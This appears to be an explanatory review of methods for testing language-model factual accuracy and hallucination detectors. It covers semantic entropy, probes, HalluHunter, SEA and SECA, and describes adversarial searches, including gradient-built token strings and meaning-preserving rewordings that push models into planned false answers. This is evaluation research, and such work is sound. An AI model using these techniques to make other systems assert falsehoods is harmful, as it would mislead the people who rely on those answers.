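# Adversarially generated prompts as tests of factual accuracy in language models and of hallucination detectors

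## Factual errors in language models and the detectors meant to catch them

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. This procedure does not check the text against facts, and models regularly produce fluent but wrong statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a separate method or model that judges whether an answer is a hallucination.

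Most tests of language models and hallucination detectors use a fixed dataset, so every system gets the same questions. Adversarial generation instead searches for prompts that cause failures. A program proposes a prompt, observes the system's response, and uses that response to propose another prompt closer to causing a failure. Because the search keeps prompts that cause failures, they are not natural prompts, the kind people type in ordinary use. The search can be aimed at the detector or at the language model, which is then called the target model.

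### False answers and unsupported answers

The term "hallucination" covers two different faults, one of which is giving a factually false answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that, when asked for the molecular target of the drug Sotorasib, sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

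An answer can also lack support in a document that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary states that the agency rejected it. A reader can find the error using only the article. A summary that adds a detail the article doesn't mention is also unsupported, even if it contradicts nothing.

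An answer can be false or unsupported by its source, and either fault can occur without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. Asked where the games took place according to the document, a model answers "Paris", which is true but not supported by the document. The answer "Mars" would have been supported but false.

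Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as output that conflicts with the training data or the input, and class plain falsehood under "factuality". On their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it calls the Tokyo Olympics the latest Summer Games, although that answer has been false since the Paris Games. The distinction is defensible but awkward to apply, because few outsiders can inspect the training data. Their own benchmark assumes that it includes Wikipedia. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition shapes what a benchmark measures. It also determines whether a detector's output counts as correct. If the same model answered "Paris", a detector that flagged the answer would be right under Bang and colleagues' definition but wrong under one that treats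 hallucination as factual error.

### Four families of detector

One family of detectors checks whether a model's repeated answers agree. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares the answer being checked with further answers that the same model gives to the same prompt, twenty in the paper's experiments. It gives each sentence of the original answer a score, in most variants between 0 (consistent) and 1 (suspicious). In the prompting variant, the detector prompts a language model to judge whether each extra answer supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. The method assumes that facts a model learned in training will recur across its answers, while invented details will vary. It needs no database or access to the model's internals, so it works on commercial models that return only text.

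Methods based on uncertainty over meanings also start from repeated answers, but they group the answers by meaning and return one number for the whole question. The standard example is semantic entropy, whose calculation is explained below.

A third approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, rather than the wording of its output. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on these activations. For each token, the probe takes the activation vector h from a layer near the end of the network and computes p = σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned in training and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. This value is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar entity. The probe takes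 very little compute and can flag an error while the model is still writing, but it requires labelled examples and access to the activations.

The remaining detectors compare an answer with a source. *MiniCheck* (2024) scores how well a document supports a sentence, then labels the sentence "supported" if the score passes a threshold, normally 0.5, and "unsupported" otherwise. One of its examples is a sentence stating that airlines blame weather and labour problems on forces beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert disputes this for labour but concedes it for weather. The sentence contains four facts, and because one of them has no support, the correct label is "unsupported".

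Of these detectors, only the source comparer uses evidence from outside the target model. It does not check that evidence, however, so it would not flag "Mars". *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) describes a detector that measures how much less probable a sentence becomes when the source is removed. Bouke acknowledges that this detector tests whether the supplied evidence supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

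### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy in three steps. They sample answers to one question, ten in their main experiments. They put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Then they compute the entropy, a measure of spread, over the clusters:

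SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

The sum runs over the clusters c, and P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. The full method estimates P(c) from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. A "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each cluster instead, so it needs only the generated text, and it performed about as well. The base of the logarithm affects only the unit, which is the bit for base 2.

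| Ten samples | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Split 5 to 5 | −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) | 1 bit |
| Split 9 to 1 | −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) | 0.47 bits |
| All the same | −(1 × log₂ 1) | 0 bits |

A high score flags a possible hallucination, but the formula does not account for whether an answer is correct. When a model is asked for the capital of Canada, nine samples of "Ottawa" and one of "Toronto" score 0.47, and so do nine of "Toronto" and one of "Ottawa". Ten samples of "Toronto" score zero, the lowest possible score, even though every answer is wrong.

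Language models repeat the same false answer across samples often enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B answered reading-comprehension questions ten times each, all ten outputs were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers only false answers to which models assigned an average token probability of at least 0.95. In models tuned to follow instructions, 68.4% of these errors were rigid, meaning that repeated samples gave the same false entity. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second is a share of near-certain errors only, which made up between 2.5% and 9.3% of all answers from the five tuned models. Before tuning, the same models made such errors on at most 0.5% of questions.

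Farquhar and colleagues aimed the method at "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and stated that it does not help with consistent errors, so none of this contradicts their original claim. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) illustrate the difference in *Rethinking Hallucinations* with a multiple-choice exam question about a pregnant patient. When they shuffled the options, Llama 3 8B changed its answer, but the instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. The two errors look alike if a benchmark includes each question only once. More broadly, they find that existing detection techniques mostly detect consistency, not correctness. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) accordingly matches uncertainty methods to unstable answers and recommends checks against external evidence where the model's underlying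 knowledge is wrong.

### Scoring a detector

A detector can miss a hallucination or raise a false alarm by flagging an accurate answer. Recall is the share of hallucinations it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Obeso and colleagues used a language model with web search to label training data for their probe. To check this labeller, they planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. It caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

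Precision depends on how common errors are as well as on those rates. If 500 of 1,000 entities were wrong, the labeller would flag 403 of them and 79 of the 500 correct ones at the same rates, for a precision of 84%. If only 50 of the 1,000 were wrong, it would flag 40 of them and 150 of the 950 correct ones, and precision would drop to 21%. The labeller is no worse in the second case, but there are far more correct entities for it to flag by mistake. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are, would fall from 0.82 to 0.34.

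AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this. It is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound answer. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Bouke notes that AUROC needs no threshold and is insensitive to how common hallucinations are. Anyone who deploys the detector still has to pick a threshold, which determines how many hallucinations it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

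A detector can score well on F1 and poorly on AUROC. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) report both scores for a range of detectors. On one pairing of model and dataset, a detector reached an F1 of 0.84 with an AUROC of 0.50. Flagging every answer would give the same F1 if about 72% of the answers were wrong.

Even a detector's AUROC depends on the model and questions used to test it. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 detectors under one protocol, reports only 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering, with newer models and five samples per question instead of ten. Huang and colleagues report 0.78 for models before instruction tuning and 0.51 after it. The 0.51 probably describes only near-certain answers, since it comes from an analysis of near-certain errors. If it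 covered all answers, it would be hard to reconcile with the other results, because Farquhar's models were also instruction-tuned.

Probes have their own weakness, which is that they do worse on subjects they weren't trained on. Yao and colleagues tested an established probe on one model's answers to biomedical questions. It scored 0.82 when trained on biomedical questions but 0.55 when trained on general knowledge. Their own probe, which removes the part of the answer's activations that aligns with the question, scored 0.77 after the same general-knowledge training.

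### Testing the model and testing the detector

One kind of search looks for prompts on which the target model gives a false or unsupported answer. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) keeps a source document fixed and rewords the question until the model's answer departs from the document, requiring that the old and new wordings imply each other. *SECA* (2025) rewords questions to raise the probability of a chosen wrong answer. Neither search attacks a detector. Sharma and colleagues use a language model to judge the answers, and this judge resembles a detector, but they treat its verdicts as correct and do not search for its mistakes.

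To search for a detector's errors, researchers need answers whose correct labels are already known. The search succeeds when it finds an input that the detector mislabels, either by missing a factual error or by flagging a correct answer.

Suppose a search of the target model finds 100 reworded questions that each draw a false answer, and a detector then flags any question whose semantic entropy exceeds half a bit. If the rewording destabilises the model, so that its ten samples split 5 to 5 between two answers, each question scores 1 bit and the detector catches all 100 errors. But it misses them all if the model gives the same false answer in all ten samples, since each question then scores 0. The search would report 100 successes in either case. A method like *SECA*, which raises the probability of one particular wrong answer, may tend to produce the repeated kind of error, but confirming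 this would require running the detector.

The 100 questions would also be useless for counting false alarms, because they include no correct answers for a detector to flag by mistake. A detector that flagged every answer would score perfectly.

A detector can fail even when the model answers correctly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, which the model correctly answered as 1 October 1998. Some of its further samples gave the full date and others only the year. The clustering step treated these as different meanings, so semantic entropy flagged the correct answer. A search for the model's errors would have discarded this question, even though it exposes an error in the detector.

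Showing that a detector can be repaired is a separate result from finding its errors. It requires retraining the detector on those errors and testing it on cases that were not in the training set.

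## Searching a body of facts for what a model gets wrong

Testing a model on every known fact is impractical. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched a copy of Wikipedia that holds 28.8 million paragraphs. They asked 25 questions about each paragraph they tried, and at that rate the whole collection would take 720 million questions per model. A practical test can therefore cover only a small share of the facts. A random sample is unbiased, but many of its questions test things the model already knows. An adversarial search relies on the assumption that if a model gets one fact wrong, it will probably get similar facts wrong too.

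### Turning a fact into a question

*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents HalluHunter, a program that takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database with more than 100 million entries. Each fact is a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Napoleon, native language, Corsican). A user chooses a topic, say emperors, and the program retrieves the matching triplets. It then joins them into a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and things connected by arrows that represent their relations.

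HalluHunter then uses grammatical rules to turn each triplet into a question. For a yes/no question, it picks the verb according to the relation's part of speech. "Native language" is a noun, so the Napoleon triplet becomes "Is Corsican the native language of Napoleon?" To get an equal number of questions with the answer "no", it swaps in a wrong object of the same kind, as in "Is London the capital of the USA?" The wrong options in a multiple-choice question, such as Latin, Chinese and Marathi for Napoleon's native language, come from other triplets with the same relation. An open question ("What is the native language of Napoleon?") needs a relation with only one possible object. HalluHunter can ask for the capital of China but not for "the city of China", because China has many cities. ChatGPT then rewords the questions to fix their grammar.

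The program can also chain triplets into multi-hop questions. For example, (Michelle Obama, spouse, Barack Obama) and (Barack Obama, educated at, Harvard University) together give "Where was Michelle Obama's spouse educated at?", and the target model has to infer that the spouse is Barack Obama. GPT-4o's accuracy on random multiple-choice humanities questions fell from 82.9% with one hop to 74.8% with two, 56.7% with three and 50.6% with four.

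Yes/no and multiple-choice answers have to match the stored answer exactly. For open answers, HalluHunter measures how close the answer is in meaning to the stored one, since "Great Britain" may be as good as "United Kingdom". When Wang and colleagues checked this measure on 500 answers, it caught nearly all the wrong ones, but 22% of the answers it flagged were right. HalluHunter also counts a refusal to answer as an error, so its failure rates include more than false statements.

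### Choosing the next fact

The first round asks 1,000 random questions of each type in each of three domains: humanities, social science, and science and technology. Five adaptive rounds of the same size follow. For every question in the previous round, HalluHunter generates a new one of the same type by this procedure:

1. With probability 0.2, pick an unused triplet with a relation on which the target's accuracy so far is below 0.4.
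2. Otherwise, if the target got the previous question wrong, find the ten entities most similar to that question's subject and pick an unused triplet about one of them.
3. Otherwise, pick any unused triplet at random.

Similarity comes from an embedding, which gives each entity a list of numbers so that entities with similar places in the graph have similar lists. The reasoning is that a model that gets the atomic mass of hydrogen wrong may get oxygen's wrong too.

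Wang and colleagues call the 0.2 in step 1 the "exploration constant", which is confusing because that step returns to known weaknesses. Only step 3 selects unrelated facts, and it runs only after a correct answer, so the search explores less as it finds more errors. If the target gets 60% of a round right, 48% of the next round's questions are random (0.8 × 0.6). At 10% accuracy, the random share drops to 8%.

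### Random and adaptive rounds compared

Wang and colleagues tested nine models: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning. The newest model was released in May 2025, so the error rates are for an older generation of models. For three of the nine, the table gives accuracy on single-hop questions, averaged over the three domains, in the random round and the fifth adaptive round.

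| Question type | Guessing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 82% → 64% | 79% → 51% | 76% → 52% |
| Multiple choice | 25% | 78% → 52% | 72% → 41% | 62% → 37% |
| Open | about 0% | 47% → 10% | 49% → 13% | 45% → 11% |

Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that models fail on up to 55% of questions, but their detailed results show error rates near 90% on open questions in the last round. On yes/no questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 ended up about as accurate as random guessing.

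Each domain has more than 500,000 triplets, so a few thousand questions can hardly have used up the easy ones. The drop in accuracy must come from how the questions were selected. Much of it came in the first adaptive round, when GPT-4o's accuracy on open questions fell from 47% to 21%. Some of the selected questions may be faulty rather than difficult, though, because a wrong entry in Wikidata can make a correct answer look like a model error, and the search then selects more questions about nearby facts.

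Scores from the adaptive rounds can't rank models, because each model gets its own questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on random multiple-choice questions in the humanities, 71.2% to 68.6%, but trailed it after five adaptive rounds, 44.9% to 46.2%. The reversal might only mean that the search found Haiku's weak spots faster.

### Stochastic error ascent

HalluHunter needs its facts as triplets, but stochastic error ascent (SEA), a method from Song and colleagues, works on ordinary Wikipedia text. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about a paragraph, each in several wordings so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing. If the target model gets more than half of the paragraph's 25 questions wrong, SEA labels the paragraph a "source error".

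SEA starts its search with 40 paragraphs drawn at random from 13 Wikipedia categories, then retrieves paragraphs that resemble the source errors found so far. Comparing each source error with all 28.8 million paragraphs would be slow, so SEA first compares the source errors with the abstracts of the 7.1 million articles, then with the paragraphs inside the closest articles. It pools the 50 nearest paragraphs for each source error and tests 40 chosen at random from the pool. It also removes every source error from the collection so that the search can't retrieve it again.

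Some source errors lead nowhere. To weed them out, SEA builds a graph with an arrow from each source error to the similar ones it led to in the next step. It then scores each paragraph p by the average error rate of its descendants, meaning all the paragraphs reachable from it along the arrows:

π(p) = (1/|D(p)|) Σ T(v)

D(p) is the set of descendants of paragraph p, and T(v) is the share of questions about paragraph v that the target got wrong. SEA stops searching near any source error whose score is below 0.5. For example, a paragraph whose four descendants have error rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.45, so SEA stops searching near it even if the target got every question about the paragraph itself wrong.

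The search runs until it has used up a fixed budget. In the main experiments, there were 20,000 questions per model, spread over 20 steps with 40 paragraphs per step and 25 questions per paragraph. Writing the questions cost about $30. Getting the answers cost from $0.35 for GPT-4o mini to $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which produces a long chain of reasoning even for a multiple-choice question.

Song and colleagues also ran SEA on four models with parts of the method switched off. When they replaced the retrieval step with random selection, the overall error rate barely rose from one step to the next. Without pruning, the search matched the full method for a few steps and then did worse. Both results support the assumption that errors cluster in text about similar subjects.

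### How SEA compares with two earlier programs

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) searches over topics instead of single facts. A language model proposes five topics at a time, such as "important events in World War II", and writes 50 questions on each from Wikipedia articles that the target can't see. The next prompt includes the target's accuracy on each topic, so that the model can propose harder ones. After eight rounds, AutoBencher keeps the topic with the best combined score for difficulty, spread between models, and novelty, which is high when a topic ranks models differently from existing tests. On one such topic, Fordism, Gemini Pro ranked 16th, although it ranked 6th on average on human-written economics tests. A run costs about $15.

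*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method with a wider scope, ACD, in which one model, the "scientist", invents tasks for a "subject", which can be the same model. The scientist writes each task as a short program with instructions and a scoring method, and discards any task too similar to its nearest neighbours in an archive of earlier ones. The archive keeps tasks the subject succeeds at as well as those it fails. In 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles, ACD produced 1,330 tasks, including Sudoku, debugging, legal interpretation and creative writing, at about $0.10 each.

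To compare SEA with AutoBencher, Song and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each. Averaged over eight models, the error rate was 0.38 for SEA and 0.30 for AutoBencher. They report this as a 26.7% improvement, which amounts to about 160 more wrong answers per 2,000 questions. The comparison is fair but limited, because AutoBencher doesn't aim only for difficulty. As designed, it also rejects topics whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views, while SEA can use any paragraph. Part of the gap may reflect how obscure SEA's subjects are.

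Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as ACD on the same budget, but they counted source errors for SEA and failed tasks for ACD. ACD discards tasks that resemble earlier ones, while SEA looks for paragraphs that resemble earlier ones, so SEA's count was bound to be higher. Song and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to ACD's lack of an outside source of facts. They also report that SEA's cost per error was one ninth of AutoBencher's and 1/599 of ACD's, though the ACD ratio presumably relies on the same mismatched counts.

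### Fresh questions without a search

Once a fixed dataset is online, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat a memorised answer. HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, avoids this by generating new questions for every evaluation. For its short-answer test, it sorts 44,754 Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty by how central they are in a network of pages, with obscure pages counting as hard. It draws 500 pages from each level, and a language model writes a question about a random section of each page.

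HalluLens isn't adversarial, because the target's answers don't affect which questions come next. It samples each level at random, so its results are stable, with a model's scores varying across three freshly generated versions by a standard deviation of about one percentage point on average. HalluLens also reports refusals separately, whereas HalluHunter counts them as errors. This matters a lot for some models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which declined to answer 56.8% of the questions and gave wrong or unverifiable answers to 26.8% of those it attempted.

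HalluHunter's results help separate the effect of using new questions from the effect of searching for a model's errors, because its random round also consists of new questions. GPT-4o answered 47% of the open questions correctly in that round, not far from its 52.6% on HalluLens, but only 10% by the fifth adaptive round. The search caused that 37-point drop. Neither program measures how much memorisation had inflated scores on older tests, which would require asking about the same facts in both old and new questions.

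Li and colleagues made a similar comparison by switching off the feedback in AutoBencher, so that the model proposed topics without knowing how the target had done on earlier ones. They define difficulty as the error rate of the best model tested. In history, it was 10% on human-written questions, 26% on AutoBencher's questions without feedback and 44% with it. In science, the figures were 40%, 14% and 48%. The science result shows that new questions aren't automatically hard, since the version without feedback produced much easier questions than the human-written ones even though it chose its final topic partly for difficulty.

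### Searches that keep finding the same errors

A search that targets known weaknesses can keep returning to them. HalluHunter tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 831 questions about prime factors, and Haiku got 31% right. It tested GPT-4o on 578 questions about the binding energy and mass excess of atomic nuclei, and GPT-4o got 25% right. The prime-factor weakness is specific to Haiku, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 60% on prime factors. But after the first few dozen questions, more wrong answers about prime factors raise the error count without revealing anything new.

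A search for a model's errors has to balance exploitation, asking more questions where errors have turned up, against exploration, asking where nobody has looked. Wang and colleagues argue that HalluHunter does this well. Their evidence is a coverage score, which is the share of entities not asked about that link directly to one that was. HalluHunter's adaptive search averaged 0.47 and random selection 0.41 for the same number of questions, although random selection did better on open questions in social science (0.56 against 0.49). The score is lenient, because asking about one well-connected entity counts all its neighbours as covered. It also doesn't show whether the errors are of different kinds.

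Their tests of the settings are more informative. Lowering the accuracy threshold in step 1 from 0.4 to 0.3 concentrates the search on the very weakest relations. This reduced coverage from 0.47 to 0.42 but hardly changed the target's final accuracy (37.3% and 37.1%), so the narrower search was barely better at finding errors.

The same problem occurs outside factual testing. In simulated driving, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that one method that targeted likely failures kept sampling the same ones. Its scenarios were the worst on average, but it found fewer failures than the paper's own method, which also rewards sampling unexplored regions. In tests of applications built on language models, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports that finding more failures reduced variety.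 In four of five case studies, however, at least one version designed for variety was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beat it on both measures.

SEA is more at risk of missing a weakness than HalluHunter, because after the first step it never again samples from the whole of Wikipedia. If a model has a weakness that covers 1% of the collection, a random batch of 40 paragraphs will miss it 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), and the search will then reach it only if it resembles something already found. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the starting set affects the results, though they report that SEA worked well from several starting sets.

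One remedy is to build exploration into the choice of the next question. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, arrange questions in a tree, where each new question branches off an earlier one. A "macro" step asks for a question on a topic unlike those already tried, and a "micro" step makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing one entity with another. To decide which branch v to extend from a point u, the program computes

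score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

N is the number of questions tried from a point so far, and E is the number of those the target got wrong. The first term is the failure rate. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the search tries a branch more often, and β sets its size.

If β = 0.5, logarithms are natural and the program has tried 100 questions from u, a branch with 30 failures in 60 tries scores 0.50 + 0.14 = 0.64. A branch with 1 failure in 4 tries scores 0.25 + 0.54 = 0.79, so the program extends that branch next, despite its lower failure rate. If the target answers the next two questions from that branch correctly, the branch's score falls to 0.17 + 0.44 = 0.61, and the program returns to the first branch.

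ProbeLLM tested twelve models, some of them newer than HalluHunter's. Starting from MMLU, a fixed dataset of exam questions, it produced questions that Grok 4.1 Fast got wrong 47% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 36% of the time. Huang and colleagues then grouped the failures by similarity. For DeepSeek-V3.2, about 120 failures on existing fixed datasets formed 4 clusters, while about 110 failures from ProbeLLM formed 10. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the failures formed 2 and 11 clusters respectively. The grouping uses the question's text as well as the error, so some of the increase comes only from the wider range of topics.

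They also suggest counting at most m failures from each cluster, so that a search isn't rewarded for repetition. With m = 10, finding 100 errors in one cluster scores 10, while finding 10 errors in each of 10 clusters scores 100. HalluHunter's failure rate and SEA's error count have no such cap, so both would rate the two searches equally.

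## Rewording questions until a model errs

HalluHunter and SEA search for gaps in a model's knowledge. Other methods start with a question that the model answers correctly and change only the wording until the answer is wrong. The error is then less likely to come from missing knowledge, because the model answered the original version correctly.

### Strings of random tokens

Early searches of this kind put few limits on the wording. Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Lies*, collected common-sense questions that language models had answered correctly, such as who won the US presidential election in 2020. They made each answer false by changing part of it, for example replacing Joe Biden with Donald Trump. They then searched for a prompt that would make the target model give that false answer.

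One version of the search starts from 20 random tokens. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token swap would raise the probability of the false answer, and lists the 256 most promising replacements for each position. It then tries 1,024 prompts that each differ from the current one by a single token and keeps the best. The search repeats the process up to 128 times. The resulting prompts look like noise, but they produced the planned false answer from Vicuna-7B in 80.8% of cases and from Llama 2 7B Chat in 30.8%.

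A second version starts from the real question and replaces only a few tokens. It succeeded in 92.3% of cases on Vicuna and 53.8% on Llama 2. All four percentages are multiples of 1/26, so the test may have used as few as 26 questions. The search limits only the number of replaced tokens, so a question's meaning can change, although Yao, Ning and colleagues describe the altered questions as keeping their meaning. For example, the search changed a question about when the Second World War started into one about where "the Second Worldysis" started, and Vicuna replied that the war began in September 2022.

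These experiments show that a model may respond to nonsense with a fluent falsehood instead of confusion, but they provide little evidence about real use. People don't type such strings by accident, and finding them requires access to the model's weights. Because a string of random tokens has no correct answer, a false reply to it isn't a wrong answer to a question. The search can also put part of the false answer into the prompt. When the planned answer was that Barry Diller founded Apple, one of the most helpful swaps inserted the word "Barry".

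### Keeping the question the same

*SECA*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, restricts the search to prompts that a person might plausibly write. It states the task as a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise log P(y\*|x), subject to SE(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X

Here x₀ is the original question, x is a rewording, and P(y\*|x) is the probability that the target gives a chosen wrong answer y\* when asked x. SE(x, x₀) is 1 if x and x₀ are semantically equivalent, meaning they imply each other and have the same correct answer, and 0 otherwise. X is the set of coherent prompts. The experiments use multiple-choice questions, so y\* is the letter of the most likely wrong option.

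One of the questions is "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", with the options 4, 8, 12 and 24. The target correctly chose 12. When the question became "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the target chose 8 and justified it with the false chain 24/2 = 12/2 = 6/1 = 8.

The constraints rule out easier ways to get a wrong answer. Changing the equation to 24 = 3p would also make a model answer 8, but 8 would then be correct. Putting "Respond falsely" before the question would make a model answer falsely only because it was following instructions. Adding stray symbols would make the prompt incoherent.

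Many earlier methods required only that the new prompt be similar in meaning to the old one. *SECA* points out that this requirement is too weak, because solving 24 = 2p and solving 24 = 3p are very similar questions with different answers. *The Illusionist's Prompt* (2025) describes an attack that works "linguistic nuances" into queries to make models hallucinate. Its rewrites also need to be checked for equivalence, because if the meaning changes, an apparent hallucination may be a reasonable answer to a different question. The attack is meant to represent maliciously crafted queries, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary rewording than SECA is.

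### The search loop

SECA needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients, so it also works on commercial models that report those probabilities. It uses two other language models. The proposer, GPT-4.1 Nano, writes the rewordings, and the checker, GPT-4.1 Mini, compares them with the original question. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with three copies of the original question as the candidates.
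2. Have the proposer write three rewordings of each candidate.
3. Compute the probability that the target gives the chosen wrong answer to each of the nine rewordings, and discard any that don't beat the best candidate so far.
4. Have the checker reject any remaining rewording that isn't equivalent to the original question.
5. Add the survivors to the candidates, keep the three with the highest probabilities, and return to step 2.

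Suppose the target gives the wrong option a probability of 1% on the original question, and three of the nine rewordings raise it to 6%, 3% and 2%. If the checker rejects the 6% rewording because it changed a number, the next round starts from the rewordings at 3% and 2% and one copy of the original. The highest probability never falls from one round to the next. The search stops after 30 rounds, or 270 rewordings, or sooner if the probability passes a set threshold.

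The checker runs after the scoring because it is the more expensive model, and few rewordings get that far. It knows the correct answer and accepts a rewording only if all of these conditions hold:

- The two questions imply each other.
- The new question adds no information beyond the original and its answer options.
- It omits nothing essential.
- It keeps the original meaning.
- It has the same correct answer.

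The checker compares each rewording with the original question rather than the previous version, so small changes can't add up unnoticed over several rounds. It still makes mistakes, and two human annotators rejected 23% and 32% of the rewordings it had accepted.

SECA doesn't check coherence during the search, on the assumption that a language model told to reword a question will write coherent text. *SECA* tests this assumption by measuring how predictable the final prompts are to GPT-2, and they are about as predictable as the original questions.

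### How much the rewording adds

The main experiments use 347 questions in 16 subjects from MMLU, a dataset of multiple-choice exam questions. All seven target models gave the correct option the highest probability on each question. The models are small or mid-sized: Llama 2 13B, two Llama 3 models, two Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o Mini, and the newest, GPT-4.1 Nano, which dates from April 2025.

An attempt succeeds if the target chooses a wrong option and then gives an explanation that GPT-4.1 judges false or unfaithful to the question. The attack success rate, ASR@K, is the share of questions for which at least one of K attempts succeeds. *SECA* reports ASR@30 for its own prompts, for the unchanged questions, and for prompts from GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG is a token-level attack that adds a meaningless string to the question and uses gradients to improve the string, much as Yao,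 Ning and colleagues did. The comparison with GCG used subsets of 218 questions to save computing time.

| Target | Unchanged questions | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

Even a model that favours the right option will sometimes pick a wrong one, and 30 attempts give it many chances to do so. The effect of rewording is therefore the gap between the results for SECA and for the unchanged questions, which is 32 percentage points for Llama-3-3B, 18 for Llama-3-8B and 27 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The 80.3% figure alone overstates this effect because it includes many failures that happen without rewording.

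GCG did worse than leaving the question unchanged. According to *SECA*, GCG's meaningless string initially lowers the probability of the wrong option, and 300 search steps don't fully restore it. At least 96% of GCG's prompts also failed the check for equivalence to the original questions. But this attack used only 32 candidates per step, whereas Yao, Ning and colleagues used 1,024, so the result doesn't show that token-level attacks are weak in general. The unchanged questions are the more useful comparison.

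On the commercial models, almost all the failures came from the rewording. Averaged over the 16 subjects, ASR@30 rose from 1% to 28% for GPT-4o Mini and from 5% to 35% for GPT-4.1 Nano. In a smaller test on about 100 questions, it rose from 6% to 34% for GPT-4. The effect varied by subject. For GPT-4o Mini, ASR@30 rose from 6% to 46% in mathematics but only from 0% to 7% in international law. *SECA* suggests that rewording does more damage when a question requires reasoning than when it requires recalling a fact. That is plausible, but the comparison rests on only about 20 questions per subject.

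The results for single attempts also show how consistently the reworded questions fail. For GPT-4o Mini, SECA's average success rate was 18% with one attempt and 28% with 30, so questions that failed at least once did so on about two thirds of attempts. For Llama-3-3B, the rates were 23% and 81%, so those questions failed on only about 28% of attempts. Semantic entropy has a better chance of catching the Llama errors because the model's answers vary more. The GPT-4o Mini errors are closer to the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses, although *SECA* does not test any detector.

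SECA's prompts were longer than the original questions in most subjects and used a more varied vocabulary in nearly all of them. *SECA* concludes that wordier, more varied prompts are more likely to cause hallucinations, perhaps because they obscure what the question is asking. The comparison can't establish this, because the proposer is instructed to write "creative", "sophisticated" or "linguistically rich" rewordings, which would probably be longer than the originals whether or not they caused errors. A better test would compare rewordings that cause errors with ones that don't.

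### Searching between rewordings

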